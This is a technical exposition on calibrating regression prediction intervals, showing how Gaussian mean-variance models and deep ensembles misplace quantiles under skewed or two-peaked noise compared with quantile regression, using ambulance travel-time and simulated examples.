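# Calibration of Gaussian uncertainty estimates and quantile regression under skewed and multimodal noise

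## Prediction intervals, calibration and the shape of noise

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price or a travel time, from inputs. Cases with identical inputs can still turn out differently, so many models also output a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, often 90%. One common method predicts a mean and a variance, then calculates the range from the Gaussian (normal) distribution they define. This works when outcomes are roughly Gaussian around their mean, but can go wrong when they are skewed to one side or form separate clusters. Quantile regression, introduced in 1978, estimates the two ends of the range directly, without assuming a particular distribution.

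In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*, Abid, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) studied 20,738 ambulance trips in the Skåne region of southern Sweden. Half the trips took 31 minutes or less, but 5% took more than 70 minutes and 1% more than 94. These figures combine short and long routes, so they don't show how much the time for a particular journey varies. But travel times varied even among trips with the same route and hour. Across 234 such groups of at least 20 trips, the median standard deviation was about 7 minutes. Traffic, weather and the nature of the incident probably explain much of this variation, but the records contained none of these.

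Suppose a model gives an ambulance trip a 90% interval of 26 to 52 minutes. At a minimum, nine in ten trips with intervals like this should finish inside them. A dispatcher may reasonably also want that rate to hold on this route, not only on average over the region. If the dispatcher plans around the 52-minute limit, the chance of exceeding it should be about 5%, since a late ambulance matters far more than an early one.

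### Quantiles, skew and multiple peaks

The conditional distribution of an outcome $Y$ is its distribution among cases that share the same inputs $x$. Its cumulative form is $F(y\mid x)=P(Y\le y\mid X=x)$. A quantile inverts this function: Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, define the quantile at level $\alpha$ as the smallest value at which the cumulative probability reaches $\alpha$,

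$$q_\alpha(x)=\inf\{y: F(y\mid x)\ge \alpha\}.$$

The range from $q_{0.05}(x)$ to $q_{0.95}(x)$ is the equal-tailed 90% interval, with 5% of outcomes below it and 5% above.

A residual is the observed outcome minus the model's prediction. Noise here means the outcome minus the true conditional mean. The two differ whenever the model's estimate of the mean is wrong, so a histogram of residuals reflects both noise and model error.

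Skewness measures lopsidedness as $\gamma = E[(Y-\mu)^3]/\sigma^3$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. It is zero for any symmetric distribution with a finite third moment. A positive value usually goes with a long right tail. *Mind the Long Tail* (Amiri Elyasi, 2026) gives the exponential distribution, with $\gamma=2$, as a reference point. A multimodal distribution has more than one peak. The travel-time studies reviewed in *Chasing Tails* (2026) often report long right tails and sometimes report two peaks.

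Two peaks often come from a variable that nobody recorded. Take a road with a level crossing that is closed for half of all trips. With the crossing open the drive takes 20 minutes on average, with it closed 35, and in both cases the times scatter in a Gaussian shape with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. A model that has the crossing's state as an input faces ordinary Gaussian noise. Without that input it faces a mixture,

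$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z),$$

where $z$ is the state of the crossing. The mean of the mixture is 27.5 minutes, a duration that almost no trip has. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) calls a prediction in such a gap a "ghost value" and cites video watch times as a practical case, because viewers engage with videos in distinct ways.

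A hidden variable can change the shape of the noise without producing separate peaks. Two equally common groups with the same Gaussian spread merge into one broad hump if their means lie within two standard deviations of each other. If the means are that close but one group is rarer, the hump is skewed. The shape of the noise therefore depends partly on the model's inputs. For example, according to the review in *Real-time Bus Travel Time Prediction and Reliability Quantification* (2025), bus travel times within narrow departure windows are close to normally distributed, while off-peak times within broad windows often follow a right-skewed log-normal distribution.

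### Changing spread is a separate problem from shape

Many kinds of noise fit the form

$$Y=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1. If $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian, a model that outputs a mean and a variance for each input can represent the noise exactly, however much $\sigma(x)$ varies. Statisticians call this changing spread heteroscedasticity. If $\varepsilon$ is skewed or has two peaks, no choice of $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ turns the Gaussian curve into the right distribution.

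A histogram of residuals pooled from quiet and noisy inputs has heavy tails even if the noise is Gaussian at every input, so changing variance is easy to mistake for non-Gaussian noise. Dividing each residual by its predicted standard deviation removes this effect if the predictions are right, but skew can remain. *A Bayesian Framework for Post-disruption Travel Time Prediction in Metro Networks* (2026) starts from a baseline with normal errors whose standard deviation grows linearly, and the baseline's residuals are still asymmetric, with many extreme values. This may be because delays can lengthen a metro trip far more than anything can shorten it.

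Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared noise of changing spread with two-peaked noise in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*. The first dataset was $y=\cos(1.5\pi x)$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4\,|\cos(1.5\pi x)|$. The second was $y=0.5\pm\cos(2\pi x)$, with either sign equally likely and a little noise around each branch. They trained five Gaussian networks on each dataset and merged their predictions into a single Gaussian. The calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated and observed frequencies, was 0.0001 on the changing-spread data, the same as for the distribution that generated the data. It was 0.0229 on the two-branch data, where the merged prediction was centred on the average of the branches and had a wide spread.

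### Coverage and tail balance

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval. A central 90% interval has good tail balance if about 5% of outcomes fall below it and about 5% above. An interval can have correct coverage without good tail balance. The intervals below are for a delay that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, and all of them have the right coverage, apart from rounding.

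| 90% interval for the delay | Outcomes below | Outcomes inside | Outcomes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 30.0 minutes (equal-tailed) | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| −3.0 to 23.0 minutes (symmetric about the mean) | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 1.1 minutes or more (no upper limit) | 10% | 90% | 0% |

With the symmetric interval, someone who plans for a 5% chance of exceeding the upper limit would exceed it 10% of the time. Part of the interval also covers negative delays, which cannot occur here. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) reports the same imbalance in simulations of conformal prediction, a way of adjusting intervals on held-out data. When the noise was skewed to the left, standard conformal intervals had too little coverage in the lower tail and too much in the upper.

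Coverage can also average out over inputs. For an interval $C(x)$ with a target of $1-\alpha$, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, distinguish

$$P\{Y\in C(X)\}\ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\{Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\}\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The left-hand condition is marginal coverage, which averages over all inputs. The right-hand one is conditional coverage, which has to hold at almost every $x$. Their example is a doctor who gives each patient a range for the effect of a drug. With 95% marginal coverage, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as higher coverage among older patients made up for it.

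The ambulance data contain a mild version of this. As a diagnostic, Abid and colleagues gave every trip the same 95% interval, the mean of the training data plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. It covered 96.5% of trips overall, 69.9% on routes with 6 to 20 recorded trips and 44.2% on routes with five or fewer. The rarest routes account for only 105 trips in the whole dataset, so even poor coverage there barely changes the overall figure. Researchers can rarely check coverage at a single $x$ on real data, because most combinations of inputs occur once or not at all. They check coverage within groups instead, and which failures they can find depends on how they choose the groups.

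### Measures and their blind spots

Calibration means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies at every probability level. No single number captures all of it, so studies report several. For $N$ test cases with outcomes $y_i$ and intervals $[l_i,u_i]$, interval coverage and mean width are

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\{l_i\le y_i\le u_i\},\qquad \text{mean width}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (u_i-l_i).$$

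Coverage and width should be reported together, since anyone can raise coverage by widening every interval. At a 90% target in the ambulance study, a point prediction with a Gaussian margin covered 93.2% of trips with a mean width of 24.7 minutes, while quantile regression covered 89.7% with a mean width of 20.4 minutes. These results favour quantile regression, but a dispatcher can't tell from them how many of the misses were late arrivals. A narrower interval can also split its misses less evenly between early and late arrivals. In the exponential example, the symmetric interval is 26 minutes wide and the equal-tailed one is 29.4.

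Quantile calibration error checks one boundary at a time. For levels $p_1,\dots,p_m$, let $\hat p_j$ be the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile at level $p_j$. One version is the mean absolute gap,

$$\text{QCE}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m|\hat p_j-p_j| .$$

The symmetric exponential interval has 0% of outcomes below its lower end instead of 5%, and 90% below its upper end instead of 95%. Its coverage error is zero, but its quantile calibration error over those two levels is five percentage points. Quantile calibration error still averages over inputs, so it can be low even when a quantile is too high for some cases and too low for others. A grid with few levels near 0 and 1 also gives the tails little weight. Some studies square the gaps instead, and *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues, 2025) uses the name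 "Quantile Calibration Error" for a different measure that assumes a Gaussian. Values from separate studies are therefore often not comparable.

If a model outputs a whole distribution $\hat F$, one can compute the probability integral transform (PIT) of each outcome, $u_i=\hat F(y_i\mid x_i)$. If the distribution is continuous and correct at every input, the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1 and their histogram is flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain that a hump in the middle points to distributions that are too wide, a U shape often to ones that are too narrow, and a triangle to bias. Resin and colleagues note that uniform PIT values guarantee the stated coverage for every interval bounded by predicted quantiles, but they class this as a weak form of calibration because the check is unconditional.

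Two further measures score the whole distribution against each outcome. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is $-\log \hat p(y_i\mid x_i)$, usually averaged over the test set. For a Gaussian prediction this becomes

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma_i^2)+\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the predicted cumulative curve with a step at the observed value:

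$$\text{CRPS}(\hat F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(\hat F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz .$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are both proper scores, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Lower is better for both. NLL depends on the units of the outcome, and a single observation far out in the predicted tail can dominate it. It also requires a density, so a handful of predicted quantiles is not enough to compute it. CRPS is more robust, has the same units as the outcome and reduces to absolute error for a point prediction. But each score mixes calibration with sharpness, which is how concentrated the predicted distributions are, so the one of two wrong forecasts with worse tail balance can score better.

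A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows why coverage and a PIT histogram are not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Four forecasters predicted each outcome, and all four PIT histograms were essentially flat. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues the correct curve. The "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 2. The "unfocused" forecaster blends the correct curve with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster, named after a meteorologist who gave an earlier example, picks at random among a curve that is too high, one that is too low and one that is too wide.

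| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

The climatological forecaster's coverage is right only on average. Its 90% interval is always −2.33 to 2.33, which contains 98% of outcomes when $\mu=0$ and about 63% when $\mu=2$. NLL and CRPS rank the ideal forecaster first, but without the ideal forecaster's score for comparison, nobody could tell from a CRPS of 0.61 that anything was wrong.

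Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 calibration measures on 26 datasets and found that they often disagreed, even about whether a given correction had helped. The expected normalized calibration error, one of the two they judged most dependable, compares predicted variances with squared errors in groups of cases. It is not dependable under skewed noise, because a distribution with the right mean and variance but the wrong shape would score perfectly. Measures of ranking can also miss a wrong shape. On the two-branch data of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, the merged Gaussian ranked cases by likely error almost perfectly, although its NLL was 0.81, compared with −0.79 for the true distribution.

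### Where the variance comes from

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, epistemic uncertainty from limited data or an imperfect model. Let $w$ stand for a model's parameters, and let $p(w\mid\mathcal D)$ express how plausible each setting is given the training data $\mathcal D$. The law of total variance then splits the variance of a prediction in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{E_w[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w(E[y\mid x,w])}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

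The aleatoric term is the average noise variance that the plausible models predict, and the epistemic term is the variance of their means. More data should shrink the epistemic term but does not reduce the noise. Because the formula covers only variances, it describes the width of a distribution but not its skew or whether it has a second peak.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the inputs. In the level-crossing example, a model without the crossing's state faces a noise variance of $2^2+7.5^2=60.25$, which data from more trips would not reduce. Adding the state as an input lowers the variance to 4. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and the features, so how to classify the other 56.25 is partly a matter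 of convention.

### The Gaussian model and quantile regression

A Gaussian model is a network trained with the Gaussian NLL to output a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for each input. Its central 90% interval, $\mu(x)\pm1.645\,\sigma(x)$, can vary in width with the input but is always symmetric about the mean.

Quantile regression trains a model to output chosen quantiles directly. It usually uses the pinball loss, an absolute error that weights under- and over-prediction unequally. A 90% interval runs from the predicted 5% quantile to the predicted 95% quantile, and its ends can lie at different distances from the median.

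## Theory: what a Gaussian model learns from skewed or two-peaked noise

A Gaussian model always predicts a symmetric distribution with one peak. Even when the noise has another shape, the model learns the true mean and variance of the outcome at each input, given enough data and a flexible enough network. Errors arise when someone computes quantiles from a Gaussian with that mean and variance.

### Why training recovers the mean and variance

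The method dates from 1994. Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, gave an ordinary network a second output for the variance, with an exponential function to keep it positive, and trained both outputs by minimising

$$C=\frac12\sum_i\left\{\frac{[y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)]^2}{\hat\sigma^2(x_i)}+\log\hat\sigma^2(x_i)+\log 2\pi\right\}.$$

This is the Gaussian NLL summed over the training cases. The first term penalises errors, but less severely where the predicted variance is high. The second term discourages predicting a high variance everywhere.

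Now take a single input $x$ and suppose there is unlimited data for it. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the true mean and variance of the outcome there, and let the network output $m$ and $v$. The expected squared error around $m$ is $\sigma^2+(\mu-m)^2$, so the expected loss is

$$L(m,v)=\tfrac12\log(2\pi v)+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-m)^2}{2v}.$$

Whatever the value of $v$, the loss is lowest at $m=\mu$. With $m=\mu$, the derivative with respect to $v$ is

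$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=\frac{v-\sigma^2}{2v^2},$$

which is negative below $\sigma^2$ and positive above it. The only minimum is therefore at the true mean and variance. A network that is flexible enough to set $m$ and $v$ separately at every input can reach this minimum everywhere. The argument needs the variance to be finite but makes no use of the shape of the noise. Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, derive the same result for several outcomes at once, where the fitted covariance matrix matches the true one.

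This is a special case of a more general result. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what maximum likelihood estimates when the assumed family of distributions doesn't contain the true one. Under general conditions the estimate still converges to a definite limit, the member of the family that is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true density $p^*$ and a predicted density $\hat p$,

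$$E[-\log\hat p(Y\mid x)]=H(p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\hat p),$$

where $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the true distribution, which no choice of model can change. Minimising the expected NLL therefore means minimising the divergence. White warns that the limit may or may not be correct for a particular quantity of interest. With a Gaussian family it is correct for the mean and variance but generally not for the quantiles. Deep ensembles and evidential regression usually build on the same likelihood, so this matters for them too.

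The Gaussian family is unusual in this respect. Suppose we fit a Laplace distribution, which is also symmetric but has a sharper peak, to exponential noise with mean 1. As the amount of data grows, the centre of the fitted distribution converges to the median of the noise, about 0.69, instead of the mean.

The minimum loss does not show whether the noise is Gaussian, because it equals $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which depends only on the variance. For example, Gaussian noise and exponential noise with a standard deviation of 1 both give a loss of 1.42. No model could achieve a lower loss on the Gaussian noise, but the true density would achieve 1.00 on the exponential noise.

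### Where real networks fall short of this limit

The result assumes that the network can represent the true mean and variance. Bollerslev and Wooldridge (1992), in *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation and inference in dynamic models with time-varying covariances*, make the same assumption in their version for time series. If the predicted mean is off by $b$ at some input, the best variance for that input is $\sigma^2+b^2$, which includes the squared error of the mean. Nix and Weigend trained a network to predict the intensity of a laser, with rounding in the measurements as the only known noise, and used the predicted variance to find where the network fitted poorly.

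Optimisation can also go wrong. The gradient for the mean contains the factor $1/\hat\sigma^2(x)$, so cases with a high predicted variance count for less. If the network fits a region badly early in training, the predicted variance rises to account for the errors as noise, and the mean then improves little there. Nix and Weigend found that this often led to poor local minima, which they avoided by training in three phases: the mean alone, then the variance with the mean frozen, then both together. The problem persists, and *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) proposes another remedy. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a test: adding a variance output should not make the mean squared error worse than that of a network that predicts only the mean.

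Noise with a long tail also makes the variance harder to estimate. The sampling variance of a variance estimate from $n$ cases is roughly $(\kappa-1)\sigma^4/n$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, $E[(Y-\mu)^4]/\sigma^4$. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and 9 for an exponential distribution, so exponential noise requires about four times as many cases for the same precision. The examples below assume that the model has learned the mean and variance exactly.

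### Skewed noise

Suppose the noise at some input is exponential with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The Gaussian model learns both correctly, so its interval at any level is $1\pm z$, where $z$ is 1.645 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval. Exponential noise is never negative, so no outcomes fall below either interval. The probability of exceeding $y$ is $e^{-y}$, so $e^{-2.96}$, or 5.2%, of outcomes fall above the 95% interval.

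| Stated level | Interval | Outcomes below | Outcomes inside | Outcomes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 to 1.67 | 27.8% | 53.5% | 18.7% |
| 80% | −0.28 to 2.28 | 0% | 89.8% | 10.2% |
| 90% | −0.64 to 2.64 | 0% | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| 95% | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| 99% | −1.58 to 3.58 | 0% | 97.2% | 2.8% |

The 95% interval has almost perfect coverage, but every miss is above it, at twice the stated rate for that side. The good coverage is also something of a coincidence, because stated and actual coverage happen to cross at about 94.7%. The 80% interval covers almost ten percentage points too much, while the 99% interval misses nearly three times as often as it should. A study that reports coverage only at 95% would show almost nothing wrong with this model.

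The tails matter most to someone planning for rare delays. Outcomes should exceed the upper end of the 99% interval once in 200 cases, but they exceed it about once in 36. The lower end, −1.58, is less of a problem in practice because nobody who knows that delays can't be negative would take it literally.

Mild skew tends to disturb tail balance before it disturbs coverage. For a distribution with small skewness $\gamma$ that is otherwise close to Gaussian, a standard approximation (the first term of the Edgeworth expansion) puts the share of outcomes below an interval with stated miss rate $\alpha$ at $\alpha/2-\delta$ and the share above it at $\alpha/2+\delta$, where

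$$\delta=\frac{\gamma}{6}(z^2-1)\,\varphi(z)$$

and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The two changes cancel in the total, so to this order coverage doesn't change at all. For a 90% interval, $\delta$ is about 2.9 percentage points per unit of skewness.

The sign of $\delta$ changes at $z=1$. With right-skewed noise, intervals wider than one standard deviation on each side have too many misses above, and narrower ones have too many below. Exponential noise is too skewed for the approximation to be accurate, but the 50% interval in the table shows the same reversal.

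### Noise with two peaks

In the second example, the outcome comes with equal probability from a normal distribution centred at −2 or one centred at 2, each with standard deviation 0.5. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is $0.5^2+2^2=4.25$, so the Gaussian model learns a standard deviation of 2.06.

| Stated level | Interval | Outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.39 to 1.39 | 11.1% |
| 80% | −2.64 to 2.64 | 90.0% |
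| 90% | −3.39 to 3.39 | 99.7% |
| 95% | −4.04 to 4.04 | over 99.99% |

The 50% interval lies mostly in the gap between the peaks, while the 90% interval includes nearly all of both peaks. The model is therefore overconfident at low stated levels and underconfident at high ones, and the switch occurs at roughly 75%. No single rescaling of the standard deviation could fix both errors, because a smaller value would bring the 90% interval closer to its target but make the 50% interval worse.

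The misses are symmetric but too rare. About 0.14% of outcomes fall on each side of the 90% interval, instead of 5%.

The predicted density is highest at 0, where the true density is about 700 times lower. The model gives a 19% probability to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, which contains about 0.13% of outcomes. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* calls this a "ghost value". In its tests on video-watching data, the Gaussian baseline was less well calibrated than plain quantile regression. The paper describes the variance in such cases as inflated, but in this example 4.25 is the true variance. The error comes from treating it as the variance of a Gaussian.

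Cervera and colleagues tested this by training a network on 1,000 points. The outcome was $x^3$ plus or minus 50 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 3 around each branch. A Gaussian model with a variable spread estimated the overall mean and variance accurately, as the theory predicts. Its curve was therefore centred on $x^3$, about 50 units from either branch. The researchers compare this to a car at a fork in the road, where steering by the mean would take the car between the two lanes. A high variance would indicate uncertainty, but it would not show that both lanes are safe.

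Peaks of unequal size can produce correct coverage with very poor tail balance. Suppose the earlier level crossing, which adds 15 minutes to a 20-minute drive, is closed for one trip in ten instead of half. A Gaussian model without the crossing's state as an input learns a mean of 21.5 minutes and a standard deviation of 4.9, so its 90% interval runs from 13.4 to 29.6 minutes. The interval covers 90.0% of trips, but practically all the misses are late arrivals, and it misses more than 99% of the trips on which the crossing is closed. A coverage check at this level would pass, although a dispatcher who allowed 29.6 minutes would be late twice as often as planned.

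### How pooling hides the fault

Skew can differ in direction from one input to another, for example when the outcome is on a bounded scale, such as the share of a video that someone watches. An average near the bottom of the scale leaves more room for outcomes above it than below, and an average near the top does the reverse.

Suppose half the inputs have exponential noise as above and the other half have its mirror image, with the long tail on the left. The Gaussian model again learns the right mean and variance at every input. Its 95% intervals perform as follows.

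| Inputs | Outcomes below | Outcomes inside | Outcomes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-skewed half | 0% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Left-skewed half | 5.2% | 94.8% | 0% |
| All inputs together | 2.6% | 94.8% | 2.6% |
| Stated | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |

Misses above and below the interval don't occur at the stated rates at any input, even though coverage and tail balance look nearly perfect over the whole dataset.

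Checks at other levels would reveal a problem but could suggest the wrong diagnosis. The pooled 80% intervals cover 89.8% of outcomes, with 5.1% falling outside on each side instead of 10%. In a PIT histogram with ten bars, the two outer bars would be about half as tall as they should be. An analyst would probably conclude that the predicted distributions are too wide and narrow them. This would not account for the skew, and it would make the upper limit even less safe for the right-skewed half.

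Other faults can cancel more completely. Gneiting and colleagues calculated that the pooled PIT distribution of Hamill's forecaster, which picks at random among three wrong curves, differs from uniform by at most 0.0032 at any level. With 10,000 outcomes, sampling noise easily hides a gap that small. Hamill's original warning, in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), was about a related chart that counts where each outcome ranks among a set of simulated forecasts. The paper adds that a U shape can come from biases that vary with conditions as well as from too little spread.

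To expose opposite skews, an analyst has to split the cases by a variable related to the skew's direction. On a bounded scale, the predicted mean would be a natural choice. A random split would reproduce the pooled result in every group.

### How far coverage can fall

Two inequalities limit the damage when the mean and variance are right. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

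$$P(|Y-\mu|\ge k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{k^2}.$$

With $k=1.96$ the right-hand side is 26%, so a nominal 95% interval covers at least 74% of outcomes. Vysočanskiĭ and Petunin (1982), in *On a Gauss inequality for the unimodal distributions*, proved a tighter limit for distributions with a single peak,

$$P(|Y-\mu|\ge k\sigma)\le\frac{4}{9k^2},$$

which guarantees 88% coverage at $k=1.96$. As Cook (2016), in *Improving on Chebyshev’s inequality*, notes, the tighter bound requires $k$ to be above $\sqrt{8/3}$, about 1.63. The multiplier for a 90% interval only just qualifies.

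| Stated level | Multiplier $k$ | Lowest coverage, any noise | Lowest coverage, single-peaked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.645 | 63.0% | 83.6% |
| 95% | 1.960 | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| 99% | 2.576 | 84.9% | 93.3% |

The worst cases are rather artificial. A 95% interval's coverage falls to 74% only if 74% of outcomes are exactly at the mean and 13% are at each end of the interval or just beyond it. In the worst case for single-peaked noise, about 65% of outcomes are at the mean and the rest are spread evenly over almost three standard deviations on each side. Both distributions are symmetric, so low skewness does not guarantee good coverage. Coverage under real noise will usually be better than these limits, as in the exponential example.

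Chebyshev's inequality guarantees no coverage for narrow intervals with $k$ below 1, such as the 50% interval, which has $k=0.67$. If the outcome takes one of two values with equal probability, both values lie exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the 50% interval contains neither. The 11% coverage in the two-peaked example is a less extreme case of the same effect.

One-sided limits are looser relative to the model's Gaussian probabilities. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits the share of outcomes at or above $\mu+k\sigma$ to $1/(1+k^2)$. At $k=1.96$, the limit is 20.7%, compared with 2.5% under the Gaussian model.

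One could also use these bounds to choose a safer multiplier. *The Three Sigma Rule* (Pukelsheim, 1994) proves that single-peaked noise falls within three standard deviations of its mean at least 95% of the time. This interval is 53% wider than the usual 95% Gaussian interval. If the noise may have more than one peak, the same guarantee takes about 4.5 standard deviations.

All these guarantees depend on having the right mean and variance at each input, which is hard to verify. In Nix and Weigend's laser data, 94.9% of training errors were within two predicted standard deviations, close to the Gaussian figure of 95.4%, but on new data the share was 88.0%. Nix and Weigend knew that the errors were not Gaussian, but for single-peaked errors with the right mean and variance the share must be at least 88.9%. So unless the errors had several peaks, some of the shortfall must have come from means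 or variances that were wrong on new data.

### When a Gaussian model is enough

The simplest case is noise that is close to Gaussian once the model has the relevant inputs. Nix and Weigend first tested their method on simulated data with Gaussian noise whose spread varied. After the model was trained on 1,000 cases, 67.0% of its errors on a much larger evaluation set were within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% were within two. The true mean and variance functions gave 68.4% and 95.4%.

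A Gaussian model can also be enough when the decision depends only on the mean and variance. If cost is proportional to the outcome, calculating the expected total cost requires only the means. If cost grows with the squared error, the variance is enough to calculate the expected cost. Whether the noise has a long tail or two peaks doesn't matter in either case.

Sums are another example, because the variances of independent errors add up whatever the shapes of their distributions, whereas intervals don't. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*, give this as a reason why aviation still relies on Gaussian curves for satellite navigation errors. But those curves are deliberately made wide enough to cover the tails of the true distribution. Training by likelihood doesn't ensure this, so Liu and colleagues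 add constraints on the quantiles.

Adding many independent errors of similar size also makes the total closer to Gaussian, though skew fades slowly. The sum of ten independent exponential delays has a skewness of 0.63, compared with 2 for each delay. A Gaussian 90% interval for the total covers 91.1% of outcomes, with 2.5% below and 6.4% above. That may be acceptable for a rough plan, but the total falls above the interval more than twice as often as below it. The skew would not fade this way if the delays shared a cause, such as bad weather.

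On real data, letting the variance change with the input can matter more than getting the shape of the noise right. Cervera and colleagues predicted steering angles from a car's camera images. Letting the variance change lowered the NLL on held-out images from −2.00 to −2.76. A normalizing flow, which can learn almost any shape, reached −2.91. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.1, so the further gain could be chance. The average loss also can't show whether the Gaussian model failed at forks in the road, which may make up only a small part of the recorded driving.

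## Theory: what deep ensembles and evidential regression add to the Gaussian model

A single Gaussian model estimates the noise but not how uncertain its mean and variance estimates are. Deep ensembles and evidential regression both try to estimate this epistemic uncertainty. In their original forms, both keep the Gaussian likelihood, so neither can learn skew or a second peak in the noise.

### How a deep ensemble combines its members

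Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several Gaussian models on the same data and averaged their predictions. They recommend five networks, each trained separately to minimise the Gaussian NLL, with its own random starting weights and data ordering. They optionally add copies of the training inputs, shifted slightly in a direction that increases the loss, to make the predictions smoother. Training each network on a different random sample of the data, as is common with decision trees, made the results worse.

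If member $m$ predicts the mean $\mu_m(x)$ and variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, the ensemble's prediction is an equally weighted mixture of $M$ Gaussians. Its mean and variance are

$$\mu_*(x)=\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m(x),\qquad \sigma_*^2(x)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

This is the law of total variance applied to $M$ models.

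To calculate quantiles, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, so the resulting intervals cannot reflect any skew in the mixture. Where a Gaussian is too restrictive, they suggest investigating a mixture density network or a heavy-tailed distribution. They found the Gaussian satisfactory in their own experiments, but those experiments would have shown little of the problem. The synthetic data had Gaussian noise, and the main comparison on ten real datasets reported squared error and NLL, neither of which measures tail balance.

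Ensembles did well on NLL. On a dataset of building energy use, they scored 1.38, compared with 1.99 for Monte Carlo dropout, which gets its variation by randomly switching off parts of one network. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but note that the advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

### Why averaging does not restore the shape

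One might expect an ensemble to capture skew or a second peak, since a mixture of Gaussians can take almost any shape. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offer some support for this, arguing that combining models can produce a more powerful one, which should help when the true distribution lies outside the family each member can represent.

Nothing in the training encourages the members to differ in a useful way. Each one minimises the same expected loss, which at any input has a single minimum, at the true mean and variance. With enough data and flexible networks, all five members converge to the same Gaussian, so their average is also that Gaussian. The mixture can differ from it only where the members disagree.

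Modest disagreement between ensemble members adds very little skew. Suppose five members predict the correct variance $\sigma^2$ and their means scatter with a standard deviation of $0.1\sigma$. The skewness of the mixture then cannot exceed 0.0015, however the means are arranged. It can be larger if members with higher means also predict higher variances, but even if the variances scatter by 20% and are perfectly correlated with the means, the skewness only reaches about 0.06, compared with 2 for exponential noise.

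The ensemble members would have to disagree even more to produce a second peak. In the earlier example with peaks at −2 and 2, each member learns a standard deviation of 2.06. Two equally weighted Gaussians this wide form separate peaks only if their means are more than 4.12 apart, so the members' predicted means would have to split into two groups farther apart than the true peaks, which are 4 apart.

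The mixture would be exactly right if half the members settled on each peak and learned its narrow spread, and its expected NLL would be 1.42 instead of 2.14. But training would pull these members back to the middle. Each would have an expected loss of 16.7 on its own, because half the outcomes would be eight standard deviations from its mean.

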